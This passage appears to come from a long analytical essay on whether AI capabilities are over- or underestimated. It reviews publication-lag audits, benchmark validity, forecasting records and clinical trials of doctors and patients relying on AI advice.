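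The numbers are only illustrations. The paper could not derive real sensitivities from published evaluations, and it says the model's strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The model also rules out false positives, so the only possible mistake is to underestimate danger, and more testing always looks better. To use it for a real decision, a team would have to add the cost of false alarms, which is half of the yes/no formula.

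## Which way published research and forecasts have erred

Two papers from early summer 2022 contain opposite complaints about how people judge AI. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many AI products do not work, and that even their critics tend to assume that they do. Bowman (2022) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers were understating what the best language systems could do. Both complaints could be true, since Raji's team looked mostly at products in use and Bowman at research papers.

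### Products that failed

Raji and colleagues began with a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalists. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and caused harm, and sorted them by cause. Some products were meant to do the impossible, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. Some had a bad design or bad data. Others broke down in conditions their makers hadn't planned for, or did less than advertised.

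In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find international students in Britain who had sent somebody else to take their English exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check these results, began to cancel visas. Experts' estimates of the method's error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Of the 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won.

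The civil-liberties group ACLU used Amazon's facial recognition service to compare photos of members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. The ACLU had used the default, and Amazon's publicity had used 80% or 85%. According to Raji and colleagues, the advice to raise the threshold appeared in manuals that users did not read. Amazon's accuracy figures may have been fair for the recommended setting but too high for the way police used the product.

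The 283 cases show that these failures take many forms and can ruin people's lives. They can't show how common the failures are, because the team selected cases in which something had gone wrong, and incident databases leave out products that work. The paper's description of a market "saturated with dysfunctional, deployed AI products" therefore goes further than its data allow.

Raji and her co-authors also object to what the historian Lee Vinsel named "criti-hype", criticism that takes a company's marketing at face value and turns it into a warning. One example is the alarm over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that claimed to profile voters, although its personality scores were barely better than chance. They count the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent AI as criti-hype too, and call it "extremely premature". They wrote that before ChatGPT existed, with products such as tenant-screening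 tools in mind, and it is a poor guide to systems released since. Their account of failures is less dated. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an earlier edition of the assessment by Bengio and colleagues, reprinted their list of failure types and warned that people who misunderstand what a general-purpose model can do may rely on it too much.

### Researchers who understated

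Bowman, a natural language processing researcher, took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained language models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, a model from autumn 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. The sample was tiny, and the lag was two years when Bowman repeated the exercise on a later conference.

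A lag like that matters when models improve quickly. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, and the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Adding DeBERTa to the BERT papers would probably have taken little extra work, because the two models had nearly identical interfaces.

Papers also cite old results after newer systems have improved on them. In 2017, two researchers showed that adding misleading text to a reading test fooled the software of the time but not people. The best system they tested fell from 81 points out of 100 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered test, but an award-winning paper from 2020 cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

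Bowman's other main example is adversarial test sets, which keep only the questions that a chosen model gets wrong. That model scores zero however good it is, and similar models also do badly. Where the right answer is a matter of opinion, a writer could build a set on which a careful person scores zero. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but some papers quoted the raw scores as if they measured general ability.

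Bowman still considered hype real and harmful. He and Raji's team both criticised Microsoft's 2018 announcement that its Chinese-to-English translation had reached human accuracy.

He did warn researchers against playing down a system's abilities to discourage its use. Suppose a company screens job applications with a language model biased against some applicants, and a researcher tells the company that the model doesn't understand language. The company sees that the model sorts applications quickly and picks people it is happy with, so it decides the researcher is wrong and ignores her when she correctly says that the model is biased. The tactic backfires because a model can be useful to its operator while harming other people.

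This is convincing where operators find out about mistakes, but often they don't. An employer never learns how good the applicants it rejected were. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, one of Raji's examples, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases, which might have looked like success to an official counting fraud findings. In such cases, a researcher who says the system doesn't work may be right, even though the operator believes he has watched it work.

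### Why researchers understate

An early version of Bowman's *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* (2021) argued that researchers played down the field's successes out of misguided modesty, to avoid feeding the hype. When he posted it on an online forum, a reader accepted his criticism of particular papers but disputed the motive. The reader wrote that academics understate existing methods in many fields, including ones with little or no hype to manage. According to the reader, they want the current best method to look bad beside their own and the problem they are solving to look unsolved, and they copy citations without checking them. One of the papers Bowman criticised cited the 2017 reading test to introduce a new system that was supposed to fix the problem, which is hard to explain as an attempt to dampen hype.

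Bowman replied that this sounded right and that his framing was "a little bit too charitable", chosen partly so that the researchers he was criticising would keep reading. He added that a growing share of the field's work analyses models rather than building them, so the wish to beat a rival method applies less clearly. The published abstract says only that researchers "often" understate in response to hype.

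If researchers are competing, as the reader suggests, a single paper may understate the old system and overstate the new one, whereas a paper that understates AI to manage hype should be cautious throughout. Another reader in the thread gave the example of a team that announced a model scoring 91% on ethics questions, against 52% for OpenAI's GPT-3, which was about chance. With better prompts and a few worked examples, GPT-3 scored about 84%, but the abstract didn't mention it.

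### The frontier lag audit

Gringras and Salahshoor did on a large scale what Bowman had done with ten papers. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers dated January 2022 to April 2026 whose titles or abstracts mention language models, and got 112,303 records. An AI model read each title and abstract, and 18,574 papers qualified as tests of named language models on practical tasks.

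Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far behind each paper was using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. They subtracted the score of the strongest model in each paper from that of the best model available to the public at the time of testing. Among the 12,668 papers for which they could do this, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. The middle half of the papers were between about 1 and 17 points behind. Roughly one paper in six had tested the best model available.

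The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have been run. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication for the rest. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. For the 746 papers that give a date and have a usable score, the median is 3.52, a third of the headline figure. Authors who report their dates may be more careful in other ways too, so 3.52 may be too low for the other papers. The direction of the gap is well established, and its true size probably lies between 3.52 points and the headline figure.

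The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year. Epoch's measure of the best models rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in the papers were improving too, at roughly two-thirds of that rate. In 2025, 810 of 8,775 papers still included nothing stronger than GPT-3.5, a model family from 2022. Most of these papers give only the name "ChatGPT" with no version, which the audit counts as GPT-3.5. A more generous reading that considers each paper's date lowers the overall median only to 9.01.

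A study of an old model can mislead when its conclusion is about "AI" rather than that model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts, plus or minus about five points, draw their conclusions about AI or language models as a class. This estimate corrects for the AI classifier's mistakes, which they measured against 231 papers coded by people. The odds that an abstract makes such a general claim rose by about 23% a year. Readers often can't work out what the claim should have been, because among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclose whether it was on.

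### Do the sceptics test weaker models?

Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered the prediction that papers with negative conclusions about AI would test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, as would happen if people who want AI to look bad choose weak models. The data did not support this. Models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a 95% interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away, so there may be no difference. A simpler analysis put them 0.77 points closer, which also contradicts the prediction. The AI's labels of "positive" and "negative" agreed with the human coders less well than Gringras and Salahshoor had required, so the analysis could have missed a small effect.

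Enthusiasts tested old models about as often as sceptics did. This fits the forum reader's explanation better than Bowman's, but it only concerns which models people chose, not whether sceptics wrote worse prompts or quoted weaker results. Readers also can't correct for the lag by discounting negative papers, because a positive paper may understate current models just as much.

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that distance from the frontier "is not distance from truth". They did not rerun any of the studies with newer models, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. A newer model may well succeed at a diagnosis that an older one got wrong through bad reasoning, but it will probably still fail if neither model was given the patient's records. Their search also missed perhaps 40% of the papers on the two main topics they checked, but the missing papers did not seem to be any closer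 to the frontier.

### Do the tests measure the right thing?

The lag audit compares models on an index built from benchmark scores, so it assumes that the benchmarks measure something worthwhile. Bean and colleagues examined this assumption in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmark papers from six leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors concluded. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

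A test's content typically doesn't match the ability it is named for. GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school maths problems, is one of the better tests, and the reviewers judge it generally valid for measuring primary-school maths. But its creators also offer it as a test of reasoning, which is a bigger claim. Models do much worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. Similarly, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

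Most of these faults make models look better than they are, but some make them look worse. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a special format, and 81.3% use exact-match scoring at least some of the time, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer in the wrong form. Bean and colleagues did not estimate whether the faults raise or lower scores overall. Their figures are somewhat uncertain, because most papers had only one main reviewer, and when reviewers coded 46 of them twice, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They also left out benchmarks that companies had released without publishing at these conferences.

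The two audits are compatible, and one study can contain both errors. Suppose a paper from 2026 reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored 60% on a set of written medical cases. A newer model would probably score higher, so 60% underestimates what current AI can do on those cases. The same figure may still overestimate how well doctors or patients would do with either model. Researchers can only find that out by testing people as they use the model, as Bean and others did in a medical trial published in 2026.

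### Forecasts

Forecasts show the direction of error more clearly than research papers, because anyone can check them once the date has passed. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran contests between 2021 and 2023 in which people predicted AI scores on hard benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the real scores fell in "the far right tail" of what the forecasters had thought possible. It reports that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, missed by the widest margin, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI experts did even worse than the forecasters. Both report that nearly everyone guessed too low.

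In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026, including his own. He had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard maths), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
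| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
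| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were more bullish than those of most experts and superforecasters. Company leaders, the main exception to the pattern, were slightly too optimistic, though anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

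Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. If a score is doubling at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to see a two-point gain and expect 10% to become 12%.

Todd's scorecard calls for some caution because he chose the questions and was defending a position he had already taken. The half-dozen misses are also not independent evidence, because the questions all depend on one underlying trend, and anyone who underestimated it would get most of them wrong. Steinhardt's contests add some support, since they cover an earlier period and point the same way.

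The errors were largest for test scores and smaller for what people did with AI. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low by a factor of three, while the superforecasters' revenue figure was off by about a tenth with five months still to go. Most forecasters were right on GDP and employment. Slow adoption and the differences between benchmark tasks and real jobs may explain part of this pattern. A hospital buyer should therefore be wary of treating a surprising jump in scores as a surprising jump in usefulness. A safety team has more reason to worry about such a jump, and if it expects a model to reach a dangerous level in two years, it would be wise to have safeguards ready well before then. None of the questions in the table concerns uplift, so they help little in judging forecasts of, for example, how well novices would do in a laboratory with AI.

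### Using a known direction in a single decision

An audit of thousands of papers can show which way a literature leans, but not how wrong any one study is. For a hospital buyer relying on a single study, the correction depends on which model she is buying. If the vendor sells the same older, cheaper model that the study tested, there is no gap to correct. If she is buying the newest model, she should raise the study's estimate, but she doesn't know by how much, because points on Epoch's index don't convert into percentages on her task and about one paper in six has no gap.

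Suppose the study gives 60%, with the standard deviation of 10 points used earlier, and she is buying a newer model. She guesses that the newer model adds 10 points and that moving from written cases to a real ward subtracts 15, so her best estimate becomes 55%. If each guess is uncertain by about 10 points and the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is about 17 points. With the same nine-to-one costs as before, her planning figure drops from 0.47 to about 0.33. About a third of that drop comes from the lower best estimate and the rest from uncertainty about the two corrections. A short trial of the actual model on her own ward would replace both guesses with a measurement.

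Publication lag does not affect a safety team testing its company's newest model, and the team's underestimates come mainly from weak elicitation. The lag fully affects legislators who read abstracts about "AI". A judge, however, may need the older research. If a hospital deployed a model in 2024 and a patient sued over the model's advice, the court would need to know what that model could do and what the hospital could have known at the time. A study of that model may be the best evidence available, even if everyone else has since stopped using it.

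## Experiments on doctors and patients who rely on AI

Trials of AI use measure what people accomplish with a model's answers, but the models are usually out of date by the time the results appear.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,298 UK adults, run between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each scenario. Participants played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind.

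The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web searches and their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
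| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model chose the right course of action when given the whole scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

According to *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, heise's news report on the trial, people without a chatbot did better at naming conditions, getting one right 47% of the time. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, with 43% right overall, compared with 20% for guessing.

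The first loss came from people leaving out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the information in the scenario, though in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

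The second loss came when participants chose from the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were right, so they did hardly better than if they had copied down every suggestion. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but in roughly half of those or more, no relevant condition reached the participant's final answer.

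Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. But the scoring can't explain why the control group did better than the people with chatbots, since the researchers scored both groups the same way.

In a BMJ Future Health column (2026), the doctor Helen Salisbury wrote that chatbots talking to real people "arrive at the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases". This wrongly blames the chatbots, which mentioned a right answer about twice as often as that. The mistake matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because a model with more medical knowledge would do little for people who leave out symptoms or can't tell which of two suggestions to believe.

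The usual substitutes for testing people, exam questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When a language model played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

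There is also no standard discount that a buyer could apply to a model's score. With the same people using the same models, the score dropped about 12 points for choosing a course of action and about 60 for naming conditions. A hospital buyer who had guessed a 15-point drop between written cases and a real ward would have been too pessimistic about the first task and far too optimistic about the second.

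### Would newer chatbots do better?

All three models are now old, and Bean and colleagues say their results are a lower bound on what newer ones could achieve. But in *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article for the public published by Gavi, they say that studies of newer systems used for triage (deciding how urgently somebody needs care) suggest the same problems remain.

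The best-known of those studies found different problems. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, a consumer product from OpenAI. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing medical chatbots, reports that the product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that when a case mentioned friends or family who played down the symptoms, the product's advice in borderline cases was more likely to shift (odds ratio 11.7), mostly towards less urgent care.

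No patients took part in this study, so it measured the tool's judgment, not what people did with it. Its exam-style format may also have underestimated the tool's triage ability. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a partial repeat with GPT-5.2, two Claude 4.6 models and two Gemini 3 models. Together, the five did about six points better on messages written as a patient would write them than on the exam-style format.

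*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, gives better evidence that chatbots can recover some of the lost information. It recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026 and had them describe their own symptoms instead of acting out a scenario. It randomly assigned them to one of five chatbot designs, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. In one design the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. In the other four, the chatbot interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and accuracy was about 28% higher on average. It made little difference whether doctors wrote the questions in advance or the model generated them during the conversation.

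The SymptomAI lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same transcripts, although these clinicians couldn't question the patients, which is a large part of their job. The accuracy check covered only the 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis, and a list counted as correct if that diagnosis was in its top five.

A chatbot that interviews people can therefore recover much of the first loss in the Oxford trial without a more capable model. Breda and colleagues did not measure the second loss, because they scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses and not what the user concluded from it. A person who reads five possible diagnoses still has to choose one and decide whether to go to hospital.

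### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Participants in the Oxford trial often dropped correct suggestions, whereas radiologists in an earlier experiment accepted wrong ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported on 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious they looked on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

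Inexperienced radiologists correctly rated 80% of mammograms when the accompanying suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones.

These figures are alarming, but they overstate what wrong advice would do in a real clinic. The 80% is the accuracy of radiologists who had just seen the right answer. Without any suggestion they might have scored less, so the drop is larger than the harm from wrong advice alone. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the main set. With accuracies of 80% and 20%, an inexperienced reader would get about 62% right overall at that error rate. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, she would get about 77%. (She might also check less carefully if she hardly ever saw a mistake, which would make the true figure lower.)

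An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten NHS breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cancers that the AI had missed.

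To measure overreliance, researchers also need to know how often doctors would have made the same mistake alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of AI help in reading lung tissue samples, in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 of those 120, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Over the whole trial, pathologists corrected 477 mistakes after seeing the AI's answer and lost accuracy in 32 readings. The AI may still have contributed to some of the 81 errors, since a second opinion that agrees with a mistake makes the doctor less likely to look again.

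In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors could see the suggestions in a random selection of consultations. In the others, the assistant ran hidden in the background, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

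When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong answer first 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. This 17-point difference is the best estimate of overreliance, but it is not statistically significant. Across all cases, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The gain might be smaller in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose difficult cases and barred the unaided doctors from looking anything up. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

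*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing doctors the evidence behind an AI answer helps them catch mistakes. The study included 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer and its cited sources from an assistant built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model. The doctor judged whether the sources supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

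The citations helped when the assistant was right and did harm when it was wrong. Among doctors who were right at first and then saw a wrong answer from the assistant, 23 of 25 kept their own answer when they thought the citations did not support the assistant's, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought the citations did. The numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Doctors who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more willing to see support for it in the sources. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a system with references is safer than one without.

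The assistant alone would have been right about 87% of the time by the paper's counts, more often than the doctors who used it. The doctors accepted some of its wrong answers and rejected many of its right ones. They adopted the assistant's correct answer in only 64% of the cases where their own was wrong.

### Who is most at risk?

Experience gave some protection in Dratsch's experiment, and other studies have found similar results. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in arteries. On scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, inexperienced readers correctly reported no aneurysm 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way.

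Less experienced doctors also gain the most from correct advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 doctors to diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone and then with help from OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024. The less experienced doctors improved significantly and the specialists did not. When o1's list of possible diagnoses did not include the right one, doctors' performance usually stayed the same or got worse. A hospital that restricted the tool to specialists to reduce the risk of wrong advice would therefore lose most of the benefit.

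Training may not remove the risk either. Sánchez reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half got ordinary suggestions from a language model. The rest got suggestions with deliberate, serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much worse untrained doctors would have done. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI. Some of what people call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

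Almost all of this evidence comes from artificial settings in which nobody would be hurt. A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is somewhat reassuring. The chatbot talked to patients before they saw a specialist and could pass its assessment on to the doctor. The researchers tried to tell from the notes alone which doctors had received the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance, so the doctors were evidently not copying its conclusions wholesale. A few patients could still have been harmed, since a comparison of notes would be unlikely to reveal one bad diagnosis in several hundred.

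### What patients lose without the AI

The best evidence that underestimating AI also harms patients comes from breast screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI-supported reading. The AI was specialised image-reading software, not a chatbot. Sánchez summarises the results from the trial's papers, the last of which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

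With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 without it, and the workload of reading mammograms fell by 44%. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers (those found between screenings) per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI may have made no difference to the number of interval cancers.

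Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. Each percentage is the share found at screening out of all cancers found either then or before the next screening (interval cancers). It would therefore rise even if all the extra cancers were slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone. Per 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found about 140 more cancers, but there were only about 21 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists might have found many of the others at the next round, and some might never have caused symptoms. The trial did not measure deaths, so nobody knows how many lives the earlier detection saved.

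Even so, a screening programme that rejected the system because of Dratsch's results would have made a mistake. It would have found fewer cancers with nearly twice the reading work, without reducing false alarms among healthy women. Dratsch's radiologists did worst when the suggestion was wrong, but the Swedish trial measured the combined effect of right and wrong suggestions, in the proportions a real system produces.

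AI has a similar benefit in colonoscopy, but doctors who use it routinely may get worse at working without it. Sánchez describes a randomized trial with 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with AI help and 40.4% without. At four Polish centres, however, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the centres began using AI routinely. The study covered only three months on each side of the change and was not randomized, so a change in the kind of patients might explain the fall. If doctors do lose skill, a hospital can't fully reverse a trial deployment by switching the AI off, because its doctors will be worse at finding adenomas than when the trial started.

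### A specialist's help for a generalist

O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested AI assistance in a field where the alternative is often a long wait. Inherited diseases of the heart muscle can kill young adults without warning, and more than half of US states have no specialist centre for the most common of them. Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 past patients at Stanford who might have had such a disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked with AMIE, Google's experimental medical system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and another worked without it. Heart specialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

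The specialists preferred the assessment with AI help in 46.7% of cases and the unaided one in 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unaided ones, and important content missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively. The cardiologists using AMIE reported that it made up something probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. One example was an abnormality that was in none of the scan reports. AMIE corrected itself when they challenged it.

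This is fairly strong evidence that a general cardiologist with such a system makes fewer mistakes when assessing cases on paper. However, no patient's treatment depended on the trial, Google helped to run it, and all the patients came from one centre. The result also depended on the cardiologists being able to recognise false statements. A family doctor or a nurse might not recognise them, and the system could then do more harm.

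### The trial in which the AI beat the doctors

Doctors in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues overestimated AI and perhaps also underestimated it. According to Sánchez, the researchers gave 50 doctors up to six difficult written cases and randomly assigned them to use ordinary reference sources with or without GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had used the model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two points, with a margin of uncertainty from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

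A hospital that bought GPT-4 because of its 92% score would have badly overestimated how much its doctors would gain. But GPT-4 scored 16 points above the doctors who worked without it, and the doctors who had it may have dismissed suggestions they should have accepted. Goh's team proposed this explanation, along with poor prompting, but did not test it. The 92% is also a limited measure of the model, because someone had already examined the patients in these cases and written down what mattered. The Oxford trial shows how much worse a model can do when it has to get that information from a person.

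Later trials have found more benefit from giving doctors AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two. In the first, doctors who used GPT-4 to plan patients' care scored higher than those without it but took longer. In the second, from 2026, doctors made better diagnoses with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors using AI did not reliably beat the AI working alone in either trial. Reviews that pool such trials find a benefit on average, but it varies a lot, and studies with disappointing results may be less likely to be published. Sánchez concludes from Goh's trial alone that AI has not improved open-ended diagnosis, which looks too pessimistic given the later trials.

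### Which error costs more

Each of these trials puts a number on a different mistake.

| Experiment | AI involved | Misestimate it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, the public | Three chatbots from 2024 | Overestimating what patients gain, by judging from the model's own score |
| Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists | Simulated | Overestimating a single answer, by trusting it when it is wrong |
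| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | Llama 4 Scout, 2025 | Both: right answers that doctors gave up and wrong ones they kept |
| Swedish breast screening | Image-reading software | Underestimating, in cancers that screening without AI did not find |
| O’Sullivan and colleagues, cardiology | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025 | Underestimating, in errors that cardiologists made without AI |
| Goh's trial of GPT-4 | GPT-4, 2023 | Overestimating the help to doctors, and perhaps doctors underestimating the model |

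For a chatbot that talks to the public without interviewing them, overestimating is clearly the costlier error. People in the Oxford trial did as well or better with a web search, so a health service that refused to offer such a chatbot would have lost nothing by it, while one that relied on it to send people to the right place would have left most of them in the wrong one. (The web search did too, of course.)

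In breast screening, by contrast, a buyer who assumes the worst about the AI leaves cancers undetected, and there is little evidence that using it causes harm that would offset the benefit of finding them. The task is narrow, and radiologists can check the areas the system marks and judge for themselves.

Whether a hospital should use an AI that advises doctors on diagnoses depends on how it weighs new mistakes against corrected ones. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors fixed 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones, a ratio of nearly five to one. In the lung trial the counts were 477 and 32, or about 15 to one. A hospital might consider a new mistake nine times as bad as an old one it failed to fix, much as the cautious buyer weighed a bad deployment against a missed good one. It would then reject the dermatology assistant, because the 23 new mistakes would count for 207, more than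 the 110 corrections. It would accept the lung system, because the 32 new mistakes would count for 288, fewer than the 477 corrections.

But nine is hard to defend as a weight here. A patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off because the doctor reached it without a computer. If both kinds of mistake count equally, both systems are well worth using. The hospital would need a specific reason to weigh the two kinds differently, for instance that the mistakes the AI introduces are more dangerous, or that doctors would have caught their own in a later test. Neither study's count shows how serious the mistakes were, so severity is the most useful thing for the next trial to record. Some people also hold that a doctor who causes harm does something worse than one who fails to prevent it. A hospital that takes this moral position should say so, because it will leave some patients with wrong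 diagnoses that the AI would have corrected.

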